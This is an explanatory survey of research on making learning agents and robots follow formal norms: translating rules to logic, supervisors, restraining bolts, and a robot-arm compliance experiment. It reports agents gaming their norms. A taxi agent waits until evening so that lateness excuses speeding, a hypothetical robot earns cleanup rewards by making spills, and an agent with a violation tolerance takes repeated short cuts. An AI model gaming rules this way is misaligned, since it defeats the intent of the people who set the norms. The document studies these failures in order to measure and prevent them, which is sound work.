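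*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tested a model on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. The model found 98.5 per cent of the propositions but treated "unless" as a simple negation when it meant "until". The same error could turn a household robot's rule, "stay out of the bedroom unless the resident answers", into G(¬answer → ¬bedroom). If *answer* is true only while the resident is speaking, the robot would have to leave the room as soon as the resident stopped.

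Part of the problem is the original wording. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) reports that manually checking a benchmark's sentences and rewriting 29.3 per cent of the paraphrases raised the models' average success by about 9 to 11 percentage points. Success still fell as the formulas grew larger and their temporal operators more deeply nested, while sentence length had a less consistent effect.

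The most effective remedy in these sources is to ask the person who wants the rule to resolve its ambiguities. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a system that translated 86.1 per cent of sentences correctly when a person could do this and 44.4 per cent otherwise. The person doesn't have to read the formula, because a program can show them short histories, such as one in which the robot opens the door and then stops, and they can say which ones break the rule.

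Formal rules need checking even when people write them themselves. In a study for *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), a tool for finding faults in such rules, eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer and a doctor, wrote 233 rules and found 40 faults with the tool's help.

### Supervisors and restraining bolts

A planner can test a plan against a formula before the robot moves. Agents trained by reinforcement learning often have no plan to test, because they have learned only how much reward to expect from each action in each state. Designers can restrict the actions such an agent may choose, or change what it learns.

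A **normative supervisor** restricts which actions an agent can take. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) describes one for Pac-Man, a game in which the player can earn extra points by eating ghosts. At each step, the supervisor receives the state of the game and uses a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic to find which actions are legal. The agent then takes the legal action with the highest expected reward. A "vegan" Pac-Man may not eat any ghosts, while a "vegetarian" one may eat any except the blue ghost. The researchers trained the agent on 250 games and tested the supervisor on 1,000, all with the same starting position. They also replaced the theorem prover with a solver for a different logical language, so the design doesn't depend on one logic.

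Abstract duties need extra rules before a supervisor can apply them. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), Pac-Man has a duty to be benevolent. One rule states that eating a person isn't benevolent, and others have to specify what counts as eating the ghost. The researchers used the supervisor to monitor test games and to guide the agent's training.

A supervisor that looks only one step ahead can let an agent reach a state where it has no legal move. For example, vegan Pac-Man might enter a corridor legally and then find an edible ghost on each side, where every move may break the rule against eating ghosts. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, points out that an agent in this position has learned nothing about the normative consequences of illegal actions, so it can't tell which violation would be the least serious.

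A **restraining bolt**, a term from science fiction, changes what the agent learns. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) consider an agent and an authority that observe different features of the same world. A cleaning robot might sense only its position and battery, while the authority's device also detects whether somebody is asleep. The authority writes its requirements in LTLf or LDLf, using its own features, and the agent receives extra reward when its history satisfies a formula. As in Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner, an automaton keeps track of each formula, and the agent needs to observe the automaton's state.

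Rewards for good behaviour are a poor fit for some duties. A robot rewarded each time it cleaned up a spill could collect more rewards by spilling things. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) therefore penalise violations instead. Their case studies include exceptions, duties with a temporal element and contrary-to-duty obligations.

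These *normative restraining bolts* need a weight for each norm. The robotics news site Robohub explains that designers had to find the weights by trial and error and retrain the agent after every change to the norms, with no guarantee that the best policy would minimise violations. Neufeld et al. address all three problems in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* by treating each norm as a separate objective. An algorithm then chooses weights that respect the priorities among the norms. The guarantee applies only to the best policy, so an agent that has not finished learning may still commit avoidable violations.

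### The Pinocchio pipeline

Alcaraz combines a supervisor's reasoning with learning from violations. His architecture, π-NoCCHIO, has a *judge* that examines the situation after each action. The judge draws on a model of each stakeholder's arguments. Take an autonomous taxi and the norm against stopping on the road:

1. The taxi company's model contains the argument that the vehicle is a taxi, which defeats the norm.
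2. The police's model contains the argument that there is a parking space nearby, which defeats the company's argument.
3. Nothing defeats the argument about the parking space, so the norm applies after all.
4. If the taxi has stopped on the road, the judge returns −1 for a violation. Otherwise it returns 0.

For each action in each state, the agent learns the expected number of violations and the expected reward. It keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest expected reward. Suppose a taxi can get 100 points by stopping on the road for a passenger or 80 by driving to the parking space at 70 km/h, but each involves a violation. Driving there legally is worth 60 points at 50 km/h and 40 at 30 km/h, so the taxi drives at 50 km/h. If every action led to a violation, the taxi could still choose the one with the fewest expected violations.

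Alcaraz tested the agent in a grid world of 100 squares with norms against stopping on the road, speeding and driving on the pavement. After two million learning steps, it avoided violations and scored 77 out of a possible 79 points. It lost two points because it couldn't tell exactly when "morning" became "day", which affected whether the taxi was in service.

A variant of the test had a more worrying result. Alcaraz removed the penalty for waiting while the taxi was empty. The agent then achieved the highest possible score without any violations by waiting until evening to pick up its passenger. At that hour, a passenger on board counted as late, and lateness was an exception to the speed limit. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance*. The agent satisfied every norm as written by creating the conditions for an exception, which a count of violations can't detect.

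He also tried a version that tolerates a small number of expected violations. With the tolerance set to 1, the taxi took a short cut across the pavement and earned more reward. This doesn't limit the total to one violation, because the agent compares its actions afresh at each step and so could take one profitable short cut after another. Similarly, a threshold on the risk of each delivery allows the total risk to build up.

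After training, the designer can remove the stakeholders' models, which keeps their contents private, and reconnect them to investigate an accident. An operator can switch certain norms on or off while the agent is running, and the agent coped with random switching in a further test. But adding a norm requires retraining the agent.

### A robot arm with a forbidden cell

Waldner and colleagues keep the rules outside the learned parts of the system, so the rules can be changed at any time. Their simulated arm pushes a 9 cm cube across a grid of nine cells, each 13.3 cm wide. The cube has to move from an outer cell to the opposite one, and the direct route crosses the centre cell, which is normally forbidden.

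The robot is banned from entering the centre, but a coloured sign can change this. The sign turns yellow after the first step, and the robot must then take the cube to a yellow check-in cell. If the cube gets there without crossing the centre, the sign turns green and the robot may use the centre. Otherwise the sign turns red, which activates a duty to enter the centre. This duty conflicts with the ban, and a further rule resolves the conflict by requiring the robot to stop. Stopping is harmless here, but it would be a bad way to resolve a conflict between rules for a car on a level crossing.

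The system chooses each push as follows:

1. A learned *world model* converts the camera image into a compressed internal description and predicts how each possible push would change it.
2. Trained read-outs called *probes* extract the cube's position and the sign's colour from these descriptions.
3. A reasoner for defeasible deontic logic uses these facts to determine what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted.
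4. The planner builds a tree of plans with up to three pushes and selects one.
5. The arm carries out only the first push, and the process starts again.

Three agents share this system and differ only in how they treat a push that they expect to be illegal. The "realistic" agent ignores the law. The "social" agent discards the push. The "deviant" agent keeps the push but adds a penalty to the plan's final distance from the goal, 6.7 cm (half the width of a cell) for each such push. It therefore breaks the law whenever doing so brings the cube more than 6.7 cm closer to the goal per violation. The planners that add up weighted norms make the same kind of trade-off.

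Each agent did 400 runs, 50 for each of the eight pairs of opposite cells. A run succeeds if the centre of the cube reaches the goal cell. It complies if no part of the cube enters an illegal cell. For the ban on the centre cell alone, the results were:

| Agent | Success | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic (ignores violations) | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Deviant (prices violations) | 95.8% | 44.8% |
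| Social (avoids violations) | 66.2% | 65.5% |

Under the full set of rules, the social agent complied in 64.7 per cent of its runs, 5.9 times as often as the realistic agent. It succeeded less often than the others because a violation turned the sign red and stopped the agent. The deviant agent, which faced a penalty for violations, complied four times as often as the realistic agent and still nearly always reached the goal, but it broke the ban in more than half its runs.

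The social agent also responded to the sign. When the centre was forbidden, it moved the cube there on 7.4 per cent of the occasions when it could have, compared with 53.5 per cent when the sign was green. The realistic agent's rate fell from 72.7 to 35.6 per cent, so the social agent's increase isn't simply a result of where the cube was when the sign turned green.

### When the facts are wrong

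The social agent broke the law in over a third of its runs, although it was designed to discard every illegal push. To find out why, Waldner and colleagues ran the same planner and rules with the cube's true position, taken from the simulator. This *oracle* complied 93 per cent of the time. They attribute the difference of 28.3 percentage points between the two agents to errors in perception and prediction, and the oracle's 7 per cent of violations to limits of the simulated environment.

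The predicted position of the cube was off by 3.1 cm on average, or 23 per cent of a cell's width. One in ten predictions was off by at least 6.7 cm, and one in a hundred by at least 19 cm, which is more than a whole cell. With errors like these, the reasoner can apply the rules correctly to the predicted position and still classify a push as legal when it takes the cube into the forbidden centre.

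Adding a safety margin, so that the planner treated the cube as extending 4 cm beyond its real edges, raised compliance from 64.7 to 88.7 per cent. The success rate rose too, because the sign turned red less often. There is little room for a larger margin. The cube and a 4 cm gap already take up 13 cm of a 13.3 cm cell, so if the cube must also stay entirely on the grid, a 5 cm margin would leave no legal position in the cells beside the centre. Margins of this size can't protect against an error of 19 cm. For such errors, Waldner and colleagues suggest *conformal prediction*, a statistical method for putting bounds on a model's errors.

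Errors can also make the robot try to compensate for violations it hasn't committed. One rule requires the robot to move the cube out of the centre if it is there illegally. The reasoner issued this order to the social agent 129 times, and in 68 of those cases the cube wasn't in the centre. The deviant agent received 141 such orders, 57 of them false. The compliance rate doesn't reflect these false alarms. With a cube, a false alarm only wastes a push, but a robot that stopped a patient's treatment because it had wrongly detected a violation could do serious harm.

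### Changing the law during a run

In a second experiment, Waldner and colleagues added a rule at the third step that obliged the robot to return the cube to its starting cell, and they forced the sign back to white. The cube was in the centre at that moment in 152 of the 400 runs. In 112 of these, it had entered with a green sign, so the change in the law made a permitted position illegal. The duty to leave the centre then took effect, and in 114 of the 152 runs the cube was in a legal cell by the next step. It eventually returned to its starting cell in 329 of the 400 runs, or 82 per cent.

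None of this required retraining, which is an advantage over the Pinocchio pipeline. It worked because the lawset already contained a contrary-to-duty rule. Without one, the robot would have been forbidden to be in the centre but would have had no instructions about leaving. Whether a robot should count as a violator if its permission expires while it is in the centre is a separate question, and a designer may want different answers for blame and for planning.

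The legal reasoning took only 16.6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 12.5 seconds of planning for every push. The lawset had only about a dozen rules, though, and a robot that needs 12.5 seconds to plan each movement is too slow for most work around people.

### Four readings of one prohibition

"Keep the cube out of the centre cell" sounds precise. A programmer still has to decide whether it applies to the centre of the cube or to every part of it, and whether it covers the whole path or only the positions where the cube comes to rest. Waldner and colleagues scored the same runs under all four combinations:

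| Agent | Centre of cube, whole path | Every part, whole path | Centre of cube, at rest | Every part, at rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 13.8% | 11.3% | 35.2% | 13.0% |
| Deviant | 55.7% | 44.8% | 68.0% | 49.7% |
| Social | 94.8% | 65.5% | 97.8% | 83.3% |

The social agent either complies almost always or fails to comply a third of the time, depending on a choice that the law doesn't specify. It complies 5.8 times as often as the realistic agent under the strictest reading, but 2.8 times as often if only the cube's centre at rest matters.

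Waldner and colleagues admit that their choice was ad hoc, since they judge success by the cube's centre but compliance by its whole area. They propose that each rule come with the measurement its drafters intended. The table also understates how much the reading matters, because they rescored old runs instead of letting the robot plan under each reading. A planner that had to keep only the cube's centre out of the cell would have clipped the cell's corners more often.

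### What Formal Raising assumes

Drechsler and Plump propose using formal ethical properties in training and decisions, assuming that all three translations have already succeeded. Their demonstrator is a short C program that compares two actions. Each property has a priority, such as 100 for protecting life, 50 for truthfulness and 40 for privacy, and the program counts violations level by level, as in Grandi and colleagues' quantitative ordering. If an attacker asks where somebody is, the program ranks lying above telling the truth because lying violates only truthfulness. Nobody has to write an exception that permits lying to save a life. If two actions violate the same number of properties at every level, the program reports that the ethical model can't decide between them.

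They offer an architecture and some worked examples, but they prove no theorem about this program and have neither trained a model with it nor run an experiment. They state that any guarantee would hold only relative to the chosen properties and the model of the world. The program receives values such as "endangers human life: yes" as inputs, and something else has to work them out from a conversation or a camera image. The results from the robot arm suggest that much can go wrong in this step, even when the only question is which cell a cube is in.

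The ranking of properties also needs checking. Drechsler and Plump mark non-discrimination as a *hard* property, and their program rejects any action that violates a hard property when an alternative violates none. Their example weighs discrimination against a minor inconvenience. But protecting life is not a hard property in their table, so the same program would let a person die rather than discriminate. A designer might accept that, but probably only after thinking about it. Listing every pair of properties and deciding which should take priority would reveal the problem before anyone trained a system on the results.

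These properties could still be useful in training. Cases where the program can't decide would show designers where their rules are incomplete, and pairs of better and worse actions could serve as training examples. But errors in the inputs would also enter the training data, where they would be harder to find than in a log of decisions.

### What to measure

A designer can't tell what to repair from a single compliance rate. The oracle helps because it replaces one translation with the truth and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. To test the text in the same way, the designer can compare the agent's behaviour under the machine-written rules with its behaviour under rules that experts have checked. The designer can test the motion constraint by having the agent plan under each plausible reading of the rule. The designer also needs to compare these results with those of an agent that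 ignores the rules, because even that agent may comply most of the time in an easy environment.

This requires a record of what really happened that doesn't come from the agent's own sensors. Waldner and colleagues log every decision with the rule that applied, the facts behind it and the verdict, then compare the log with the simulator. For a physical robot, an external camera or a human observer would have to take the simulator's place. A useful report would contain at least these figures:

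| Measure | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Violations per run and per decision, for each rule | Rare errors that add up over a long run |
| Repairs and refusals without a real violation | Harm done by false alarms |
| Time from a violation to its repair | Whether contrary-to-duty rules work |
| Largest errors in the facts, as well as the average | Whether a safety margin is wide enough |
| Task success, including runs where the agent stopped | Compliance through inactivity |
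| How often the agent brings about an exception | Norm avoidance |

For the last measure, a designer can remove an exception and see whether the agent's earlier behaviour changes. If the taxi stops waiting for the evening once lateness no longer excuses speeding, it had been waiting so that it would be allowed to speed.

The number of runs limits what these figures can show. With 400 runs, a compliance rate of 64.7 per cent has a margin of error of about 4.7 percentage points, which is small enough to tell the three agents apart. But 400 runs are too few to assess the risk of serious harm. If a robot injured nobody in 400 runs, its true injury rate could still be as high as 0.75 per cent, or one injury in 133 runs, at 95 per cent confidence.

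Some norms have no agreed measure. Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, give the example of an environmental-monitoring drone. Aviation law sets fixed limits, but how much the drone may disturb wildlife can depend on the season, the place and the views of people nearby. They argue that designers should specify how the system learns about such preferences, updates them and resolves conflicts within legal limits. Their paper is a research agenda and includes no tests. Nobody can calculate how often the drone complies until the people concerned agree on an acceptable level of disturbance. Once they agree, a designer can also measure how quickly the drone changes its flights in response.
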